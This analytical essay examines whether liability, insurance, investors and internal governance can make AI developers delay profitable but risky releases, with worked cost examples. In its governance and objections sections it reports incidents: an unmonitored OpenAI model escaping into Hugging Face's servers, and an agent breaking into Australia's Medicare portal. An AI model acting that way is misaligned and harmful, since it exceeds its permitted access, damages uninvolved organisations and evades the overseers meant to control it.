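But this method works best for paperwork, because anyone can see that a risk tier is missing from a report, while only somebody with access to the model can check whether its filters stop 95% of attacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* partly concedes this, saying that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and fuller reports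 of serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but its recommendations would subject both companies to more scrutiny.

The criticism has less force where somebody else sets the standard. Just as the tugboat's owners could not defend themselves by pointing to what other owners did, a developer could not escape a negligence claim merely by publishing a weak framework. The European Commission can also reject a framework as inadequate. But a negligence claim normally requires that somebody has already suffered harm, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. American states could close this gap by keeping the companies' frameworks and adding a minimum standard that no company can rewrite. The bill that New York's legislature originally passed included such a minimum in its ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk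 of critical harm.

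## Can insurance, liability and customers make safety profitable?

Since American fines are too small to change a large release decision, some researchers want to reward safety instead. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four ways to do this: insurance, audits, purchasing requirements and investors' checks before they invest. All four need evidence of which models are safer, because insurers and customers can't reward safety without it.

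In the release example, somebody would have to make the tested model worth another $170 million to the developer before it would wait.

### What testing is worth to an insurer

An insurer has an interest in safety because it pays for accidents. If it covers the developer's whole $2 billion liability for a year, it expects to pay out $40 million at a 2% risk of an accident and $10 million at 0.5%. These are also the fair premiums if we ignore the insurer's costs and profit. Testing that lowers the risk from 2% to 0.5% can therefore save the developer $30 million in premiums, which equals its expected saving without insurance.

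| Arrangement | Premium without testing | Premium with testing | What testing saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | None | None | $30 million in expected liability |
| $2 billion of cover, and the insurer does not check | $40 million | $40 million | Nothing |
| $2 billion of cover, priced on test results | $40 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $20 billion of liability and cover, priced on test results | $400 million | $100 million | $300 million |

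The second row shows moral hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else pays for accidents. The developer saves more than the $200 million it gains from speed only in the last row, where the law makes it liable for all the harm. Insurance mostly passes on whatever liability the law creates.

Real premiums are higher because an insurer that promises $2 billion must have the money available, but this does little to increase the discount for testing. If the insurer's investors want 8% a year for tying up that sum, the premium rises by $160 million whether or not the developer tests. The developer then pays $200 million without testing or $170 million with it, so the discount is still $30 million.

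Insurers can also insist on safety standards, audit their clients or refuse to pay claims, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If the developer needed insurance to release its model, and every insurer demanded three months of testing, it would have to wait. But a rival insurer could offer to cover the untested model for slightly more than $40 million, and the developer would accept.

Insurance has a mixed record of improving safety in other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers funded safety research, enforced safety codes and even lobbied for stricter laws. In other cases, insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to meet requirements superficially and hide information. Trout finds that insurance can improve safety most for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers do little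 to punish companies for these accidents and companies tend to be overconfident about them. Ordinary policies typically exclude such catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

### Insurers are excluding AI

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they did not mention AI. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" systems that generate text, images, code or other content.

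In July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). How many will use them may become clear only as policies come up for renewal. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Policies that still don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims, according to a think-tank report (covered in Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

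Insurers have little loss history on which to base prices. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which companies that only use AI hardly appear. An insurer could use such data to estimate the cost of a copyright claim, but not the cost of an epidemic.

They also worry about losses that strike many clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the accidents are independent, claims will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500, so an insurer with $200 million is fairly safe. Now suppose all 1,000 clients use the same model and one flaw makes them all fail at once. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Adding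 more clients who use that model only increases the possible loss.

Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated AI inspection system that approves a factory's entire run of faulty products, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest passing some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds would bring in more capital, but they sometimes pay out too much or too little because the event that triggers payment may not match the actual loss.

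A few companies are selling new insurance for AI. In early 2026, AIUC issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. Traditional insurers back the policy, which covers financial losses from hallucinations (false statements by the AI) and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor its clients' AI agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk itself, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). Neither company appears to have published its premiums, so outsiders cannot tell how large a discount customers get for safer agents. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government policy to help this market grow, mainly because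 businesses would adopt AI faster if they could insure it.

### Certificates and large customers

Customers usually cannot test a model themselves, but they can pay more for one that an auditor has certified. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite the video-call company Zoom, whose security flaws drew attention when its use soared during the COVID-19 pandemic. Zoom hired two outside security firms and introduced stronger encryption. It had a good commercial reason, since the people at risk were its own users, who could have left.

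Companies usually pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. AIUC tries to solve this by combining a standard, an audit and insurance. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, draws on the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, according to Fortune (2025). A company that meets the standard gets a certificate to show cautious customers and can buy insurance. Whoever insures the agent loses money if the certificate is worthless, and so has a reason to want a strict audit.

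AIUC's founders and Trout compare this with the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings (Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*). The comparison works well for bad advice from a voice agent, because such failures are frequent enough for an insurer to learn which precautions work, but less well for a catastrophe that has never happened. The plan also depends on who bears the loss. If other insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC could earn fees from lenient certificates without losing much itself.

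A large customer can put more money at stake than an insurer because it can refuse to buy. If the developer has a 40% profit margin, losing a $425 million contract would cost it $170 million in profit, enough to make it wait for the tests. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point to the US military, with its $916 billion annual budget, and to NASA's Apollo programme, whose strict reliability requirements forced suppliers to improve.

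NASA had a reason to pay for safe equipment, because its own astronauts would have died if the equipment had failed. A private company buying an AI model has no similar reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A government might have one, because it has to deal with epidemics and attacks on the power grid, and it can demand tests that benefit people who never use the model. But strict requirements can keep small suppliers out, as Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge.

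Business customers can also demand an indemnity, a promise that the developer will pay for certain losses they suffer from using its model. Anthropic has given some customers indemnities with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An indemnity gives the developer a reason to prevent the losses it covers, but it does not help anyone outside the contract, such as a hospital that criminals attack using the model.

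### What investors pay for

Investors could reward safer developers by paying more for their shares. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe how an investor adjusts an expected return for risk:

value = E − λσ

E is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes that variation. In the release example, waiting for the tests lowers E by $170 million. It also reduces the risk of the $2 billion payment from 2% to 0.5%, which lowers the standard deviation of that payment from $280 million to $141 million, a difference of $139 million. An investor would therefore prefer to wait only if λ is above 170/139, or about 1.2.

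That is already a strong dislike of risk, and the real figure would be much higher. If the developer's other profits vary independently with a standard deviation of $2 billion, the tests reduce the standard deviation of its total profit by only about $15 million, and λ would have to be almost 12. An investor who owns shares in many companies would hardly notice the reduction. Moreira Tomei and colleagues add that enthusiasm for AI makes investors less cautious.

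Their main example of investor pressure is BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, and its market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%. Investors then demanded fuller information about the company's risks. This example supports the case for liability more than the case for disclosure, because investors had a lot to lose from a company that was rich enough to pay. They also applied the pressure after the spill.

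AI developers that sell shares to the public have to describe their risks. The risk section of Anthropic's October 2026 filing has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In it, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). A shareholder who cares only about money could respond to the second warning by asking for less testing.

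In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about AI's risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. Other companies' disclosures have similar gaps. In the sample examined in Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), 64% of companies disclosed something about fairness or bias, 32% about effects on workers and only 6% about national or global security. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, has since drafted *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) on what companies should tell investors about AI.

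### Two frameworks for companies

Partnership on AI has also drafted a Corporate AI Risk Assessment Framework for directors, senior managers and investors. It covers the whole company, including its suppliers and customers, rather than one AI system. Partnership on AI's *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management* explains that the framework lists the topics a company should assess, including effects on workers, and leaves the process to standards such as NIST's.

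The benefits Partnership on AI promises from its framework are mostly commercial: easier compliance, less liability, more trust, fewer disruptions and a better competitive position. The framework doesn't combine them into a single return-on-investment figure. Partnership on AI is still asking for feedback and for companies willing to try the framework, and it does not appear to have published any results.

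Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, in *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics*, do calculate a return. Their framework, which came out of the University of Notre Dame and IBM, counts three kinds:

- **Economic returns**, such as extra sales or a fine the company avoids.
- **Reputational returns**, such as trust that later brings in customers and employees.
- **Capabilities**, meaning skills and tools the company can use again.

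In their worked example, a company with $100 million in revenue spends $1 million on a system for managing AI risks. It avoids a $6 million fine the next year, which is worth $5.4 million after a 10% discount for the delay. Subtracting the cost leaves $4.4 million, a return of 440%. Good publicity worth another $450,000 raises the return to 485%. The company then spends $300,000 more to use the system for software testing as well, which saves it $450,000. The total gain rises to $5 million, but the return falls to 385% because the company has now spent $1.3 million.

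These figures assume that the company was certain to pay the maximum fine without the system and to avoid it with the system. If the chance of the fine were only 10%, avoiding it would be worth $540,000, and the first return would become a loss of 46%. The company would break even at about 19%. Bevilacqua and colleagues call the example oversimplified and write that the framework is "not backed by data".

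The framework leaves out the benefit to society, as the release example shows. Three months of testing cost the developer $200 million and bring back $30 million, a return of −85%. For society, the return is +50%, because the tests prevent $300 million of harm. Publicity and reusable skills would have to be worth $170 million to the developer for it to break even. IBM has turned the framework into an online tool, the *ROI in AI Ethics Framework Calculator*. The tool includes advice to consider the effect on society as well, but as part of a broader assessment outside the calculated return.

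*The AI ethics trust engine*, a later IBM Institute for Business Value report, surveyed 915 executives. Companies that devoted the largest share of their AI budgets to ethics reported 34% more operating profit from AI in 2023 than those that devoted the smallest. This is weak evidence that ethics spending pays. The executives estimated the profits themselves, and IBM sells related services. Companies that already make money from AI can also afford to spend more on ethics. IBM itself says the spending explains only a modest part of the benefit. In the same survey, 62% of executives reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values.

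### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a law that makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes stops working when the company runs out of money. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose the accident in the release example would do $100 billion of harm, and the developer owns $5 billion. Testing would still cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%. This prevents $1.5 billion of expected harm but saves the developer only $75 million, so it releases the model without testing and keeps the $200 million. It also has no financial reason to spend money on reducing the harm from $100 billion to $10 billion, because either amount would bankrupt it.

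Anthropic warns in its filing that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic incident, and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover one (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

#### Compulsory insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes liability and insurance rules modelled on those for nuclear power. Only the frontier developer would be liable for a catastrophe, whether or not it had been careless. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to buy insurance. In the later paper, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer for the major developers, ideally one that they own together, so that no developer could shop around for an insurer that asks fewer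 questions. Trout would also stop each developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns, since that would leave the risk in the same company.

Insurance covering about $13.3 billion of the $100 billion in losses would be enough to give the developer a reason to wait. Testing lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points, which would reduce the premium on that cover by $200 million. Most of the victims' losses would remain unpaid.

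The weakness is that the discount depends on the insurer's estimate of how much the tests lower the risk. If the insurer thought they lowered it by only 0.15 points, the discount would shrink to $20 million. If the developers owned the insurer, they would also all benefit from low premiums, at least until the first accident. But each would have to help pay for the others' accidents, which gives them a reason to watch one another.

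#### Punitive damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a smaller accident of a kind that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of uninsurable harm. Suppose that for every catastrophe there are 200 such accidents, and that each accident causes $10 million of damage. A court would add $475 million to each claim to account for the $95 billion that the developer could never pay. The developer could afford that, and would have a strong reason to prevent even the small accidents.

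*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The punitive damages in the example are more than 47 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards far above nine times will be constitutional. The signal to developers would also be noisy, because judges and juries would have to estimate how closely the small accident was related to the catastrophe. If there were really 2,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, the right amount would be $47.5 million. If a catastrophe came without any warning accidents, the developer would never pay.

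#### State backing

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* recommends making the government the insurer of last resort, as it already is for some terrorism and nuclear risks. The government would charge developers a fee based on their risk and cover any harm beyond what companies can pay. For the $95 billion in the example, the fair fee would be $1.9 billion a year without testing and $475 million with it. Testing would save the developer more than $1.4 billion in fees, seven times what it would gain from speed.

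This is the largest incentive of the three, but the government would have to estimate the risk well and resist pressure to charge less. If it put both risks at a twentieth of their true level, testing would cut the fee by only about $71 million. The developer would also save $75 million on its own liability, but the total of about $146 million is less than the $200 million it gains from speed, so it would release immediately. Taxpayers would then be covering the harm at a twentieth of the proper price, which could be worse than having no scheme if it made investors and customers less careful.

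*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* concedes that governments also could not compensate anyone for human extinction. They could still charge developers for creating that risk, but the charge would be a tax rather than insurance, and nobody could use past claims to check the risk estimate used to set it.

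## Who inside a company can stop a profitable release?

If neither the law nor an insurer makes waiting profitable, a release will go ahead unless somebody inside the company refuses to approve it. Suppose the safety team in the release example asks for the three months of extra testing, which would cost the developer a net $170 million. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the team could not order the delay itself. It would have to persuade people who are also responsible for the company's revenue.

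### From the safety team to the board

OpenAI sends a model's test results to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group of leaders that reviewed Astra. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides and can accept whatever risk remains. Management can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". Management also appoints the members for one-year terms, so a member who objected too often might not be reappointed.

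The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework does not require the board's approval before a release. If the directors learned of the skipped tests a week after launch, they could withdraw the model, but they could not undo what criminals had already done with it.

These rules date from April 2025 and still appear to apply. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework refers readers to the same appendix for details of deployment decisions. The revision OpenAI began in August does not appear to have changed who makes the final decision.

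The teams below the advisory group have changed. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in what the company called streamlining before a stock-market listing. OpenAI denies disbanding it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. That could work well if Jain can combine their findings and raise objections with the company's top leadership, but the published rules give the head of safety no veto.

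At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body described below, after approving the report.

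Requiring a second signature helps only if the second person can safely refuse to sign. The policy does not specify what happens if the two signatories disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than before each release, although it adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

The exception is that the board and the trust must approve a report that relies heavily on a comparison with competitors' risks. Oddly, they have no such veto when management wrongly concludes that its model is safe, though the board could still use its ordinary power over the company's executives.

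### What a public benefit corporation can refuse

Both companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic's purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

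In the release example, directors could run the tests and give up $170 million without breaching their duty to shareholders. They could probably also release immediately, because courts give wide discretion to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. The legal form therefore protects a cautious board but does little to make a reckless one wait. Even in an ordinary corporation, directors can usually defend a delay as good for the business in the long run.

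Only shareholders can sue over this balance, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) gives Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion, which would make that stake worth about $19 billion. Once a company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so a listing would let far more shareholders sue for the public purpose. Somebody injured in an accident who owned no shares would still have no claim under this rule.

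### The foundation and the trust

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that is supposed to consider more than profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of shares. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, lists the foundation's main powers, which come partly from agreements with state attorneys general. Anthropic's trust also holds special shares, and its five members have no financial interest in the company, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

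| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Appoints them and can remove them | Elects some of them, with a majority as the original plan |
| Releases | Its safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Must approve the Risk Report when a comparison with competitors plays a major role |
| Information | Its committee can demand reports | Gets Risk Reports and regular briefings, and can request an outside review |
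| Lawsuits | Could sue as a large shareholder | No special right to sue under the safety policy |
| Known use of its powers | No publicly known case of blocking a release | Has appointed directors, but has not publicly blocked a release |

The foundation has the stronger powers on paper. It owns only 26% of OpenAI, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, according to Fortune (2026), but its special shares let it control the board whatever the other owners want. On safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits.

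A July 2026 commentary in Fortune points out that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions". Skipping three months of tests to earn $200 million, for example, would be both a safety decision and a commercial one. The directors would be allowed to weigh profit if management presented it as a choice of launch date, but not if it was presented as a safety matter.

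The mission is also open to interpretation. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the version in its 2025 tax filing no longer mentions safety. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a useful model three months earlier serves humanity. The rule excludes profit as a reason, but it allows other reasons that people in a profitable company tend to find persuasive.

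The foundation also has a financial stake. Its 26% share of the $170 million would be about $44 million, which it could otherwise spend on charity. Most of its directors sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

The trust, by contrast, has no financial stake but less direct power over a release. It works mainly through the board, where its appointees have included Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Both know how to run a technology company, but neither made a career in AI safety. Anthropic has announced that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, has joined the trust itself.

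Shareholders may be able to weaken the trust. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent. Before the company's public filing, PitchBook (2026) noted that investors did not yet know what the trust's status would be once the company was listed. The trust's independence will depend partly on how hard it is for the new shareholders to assemble that majority.

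### Going public

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft for a stock-market listing on 1 June 2026 and filed publicly in October. OpenAI also filed a confidential draft in June and was considering a listing as early as September, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Fortune (2026) described the two companies as racing to the market. So they began competing for investors as well as customers just as their models were becoming harder to control.

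AllMind calculates that at a valuation of $2 trillion, Anthropic would be worth 42.6 times the $47 billion yearly revenue rate it stated in May. Buyers at that price would be paying mostly for future growth. They might forgive a delay that cost $170 million, but not one that suggested a competitor had taken the lead.

Anthropic warns in its filing that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. This warning can protect cautious managers, because shareholders who bought after reading it would struggle to argue in court that a safety delay had deceived them. Axios expects that Anthropic's public purpose could lead some investors to pay less for the shares, as they should if they believe the company will sometimes give up profit for that purpose.

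The public gets no such warning from a confidential draft. The July commentary in Fortune called for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions to it until the company fully disclosed its governance risks. Investors who do not know that a foundation can overrule the company on safety are more likely to fight the foundation when it does.

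### Three lines of defence

Banks and insurers often organise risk management into "three lines of defence". The people who take a risk in their daily work manage it first. Specialists in a separate department set limits and check that those people keep to them. Internal auditors then examine both groups and report to the board, so that the chief executive cannot easily suppress bad news.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
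|---|---|---|
| Taking the risk | Teams that train and release models | Teams that train and release models |
| Checking it | Safety teams and the Safety Advisory Group | Authors of the Risk Report and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Independent audit | Compliance reviews, security audits and a pilot with outside assessors | Outside review of procedures about once a year, and of some Risk Reports |

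Both companies have people in the first two roles, though the roles are not fully separate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy and receives complaints about breaches of it. A bank would have the same problem if its head of risk approved a loan and then investigated whether the approval broke the rules. Anthropic partly corrects for this by letting staff complain to other people, including a board member if the complaint is about the officer.

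Independent audit is the least developed part. In November, OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes on-site assessments of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors can discover things that an outsider reading a framework cannot, but the published release procedure gives them no vote. The safety teams and auditors that the White House accord requires by 31 December could fill more of the gap.

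*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident because it had underestimated what the model could do. The people who judged the model's abilities had, in effect, also decided that nobody needed to watch it. An independent auditor might have noticed this weakness before the incident, and could have asked for a list of every unmonitored run and the reason for each.

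The EU's code of practice comes close to requiring all three lines. Signatories should separate the executive who monitors systemic risk from those who run research and product development, and somebody else should provide assurance to the board. But having all three lines does not guarantee that they work. JPMorgan Chase had them in 2012 and still lost about $6.2 billion on trades from its London office. Traders there had repeatedly exceeded their risk limits, and a new risk model had roughly halved the reported risk. An AI developer could make the same mistake by switching to a more lenient test when a model is about to fail the old one.

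### What employees stand to gain or lose

Neither company's framework explains how safety work affects pay or promotion, so a researcher who finds a reason to delay a launch may not know whether the finding will count as good work. The EU's code treats suitable incentives for risk staff as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but developers publish little that outsiders could use to check those incentives.

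Employees often own shares, though. Suppose an employee holds $5 million of shares in a company worth $965 billion. A delay that costs the company $170 million lowers the value of those shares by less than $900. If investors take the delay as a sign that the company is losing its lead and the shares fall 5%, the employee loses $250,000. Shareholdings therefore give staff little reason to oppose an ordinary delay but a strong reason to oppose one that lets a competitor get ahead. The models of racing developers predict the most dangerous shortcuts in that same situation.

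Shares can also discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees in its exit documents with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. Anthropic now promises in its policy that non-disparagement agreements will not stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

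Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. Before July 2026, Anthropic promised the full text to all staff with regular security clearance. It attributes the change to the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth. These reasons are reasonable, but fewer employees can now compare the whole report with what they see at work.

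California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that the tests had been skipped would have to rely on more general laws, which mainly protect reports of illegal conduct and so may not cover a dangerous release that is legal.

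A stock-market listing would make it safer for an AI developer's employees to report lies about safety. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, including false claims about safety tests if those claims would matter to investors. But a listing would also give employees a larger financial interest in releasing products quickly.

### Will the money win?

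The best evidence that investors and staff can override a board's formal authority comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and most of them said they might join Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Many employees had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

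The dispute was not about a particular release, and employees had other motives, including loyalty and anger at a board that explained very little. But it shows that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive is much less useful if nearly everyone who runs the company will leave too. The foundation still has this right and would face the same difficulty.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is the strongest evidence on the other side. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of development for safety, and that its own framework committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold. A rule written before Astra existed therefore seems to have influenced an expensive decision.

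It is harder to say how much the framework influenced the decision. It called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, but some smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. According to OpenAI, it restarted its largest run on 28 August and announced four days later that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The Hugging Face incident had also just given management its own strong reason to slow down. No published account shows the advisory group, the board or the foundation forcing management to act against its wishes.

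Anthropic's record is also mixed. In April 2026, about a month before its confidential filing, it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. A company that only wanted to please investors would have had little reason to do this. Two months earlier, though, it had dropped its general promise to wait for adequate safeguards, and the trust did not publicly object.

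The evidence so far suggests only that written rules can help managers who already want to delay a release. Nobody has shown that these bodies can stop a release that managers want. The most informative case would be the foundation's committee or the trust's directors blocking a profitable release against management's wishes, and management complying, with no recent accident or lawsuit to explain it.

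Such cases may be rare, so outsiders would also need a record of ordinary release decisions. Suppose a safety group advises delay five times in the two years before a stock market listing, and management agrees every time. If management agrees only once in five similar cases after the listing, shareholders have probably changed management's behaviour. But if the group stops objecting because it expects to lose, management can appear to follow all its advice. The record would therefore need to include test results as well as the advice.

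OpenAI could publish some of this soon. Not For Private Gain sets out what a forthcoming OpenAI report should include so that the public and the attorneys general can judge whether the company is following its mission. A list of every safety recommendation that management rejected, with management's reasons, would be more useful than another description of who can make them.

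## What are the main objections to profit-driven deployment, and does the record support them?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the safety advice their managers reject, so outsiders have to judge AI companies by the releases, delays and withdrawals they can see. A bad release rarely proves that a company put profit before safety, though critics often treat it as proof.

### What would show that profit drove a decision?

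The best evidence that profit drove a release would be an internal document giving revenue as the reason. Evidence that managers met a launch date by overriding a safety team's advice, or dropped a safeguard because it cost too much, would be nearly as good. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to give up its general promise to pause is a partial example, because the company named competition as a reason.

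A harmful outcome alone is much weaker evidence that a developer put profit before safety. In the earlier release example, three months of testing lower the chance of an accident from 2% to 0.5%. If half of all developers run the tests, a fifth of the accidents will still happen to developers that ran them. A developer that skipped the tests may have wanted the extra $200 million, or may have believed that the tests would find nothing.

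Good behaviour needs the same scrutiny. A company that says it is delaying a model for safety might be protecting the public, or its model might work badly. The delay is better evidence of restraint if the company gave up something valuable and had no other good reason to wait.

### Strangers who never agreed to the risk

One objection to profit-driven deployment is moral. A developer's work can endanger people who have no dealings with the developer. They did not agree to the danger and usually cannot avoid it, and most of the money goes to the developer and its investors. If it is wrong to expose people to serious danger for one's own gain without their agreement, the developer does wrong even if it is neither greedy nor careless and no accident happens.

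Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 illustrate this objection well. In July, a hacking test led OpenAI's models into the servers of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Australian magazine Information Age, the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australians could not have agreed to this risk or taken precautions in the meantime, because nobody had told them about it.

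Neither case shows that profit was the motive. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski et al., 2026) examined public traces of OpenAI agents that had targeted Australian government sites and other organisations between March and September. The agents seem to have been looking for health statistics and other public data, possibly as part of an evaluation. If the agent in the Medicare breach was doing similar work, it was not serving a paying customer.

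Cost could still have influenced OpenAI's earlier decision about which runs to monitor, because monitoring uses a lot of computing power. But OpenAI had also underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and no public document shows that cost played a part, though California's lawsuit may yet produce one. The long delay before Australia learned of the breach is equally ambiguous, since a company might stay silent to avoid bad publicity or might be slow to discover what its agent has done.

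Defenders of early release reply that delay also harms people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise those who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles found that its driverless taxis in American cities had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. At that rate, if human drivers would cause 100 such crashes in a year, delaying the cars by a year would mean about 82 avoidable crashes. Pedestrians would be among the injured, so the cars also benefit people who never buy a ride.

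Requiring consent from everyone at risk would also rule out building power stations or flying aircraft over towns. Societies instead let public authorities set limits on everyone's behalf. California, for example, requires a state permit for driverless taxis. A developer can release a frontier model in the United States without a permit, so the developer itself decides how much risk other people bear.

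The cost of delay is also easy to overstate. If a model is worth $600 million a year to its users beyond what they pay for it, a three-month delay costs them $150 million, not the model's entire future value. The loss is smaller if they can use the previous model or a competitor's while they wait. An earlier release also mostly benefits the model's users, while many of the people at risk never use it.

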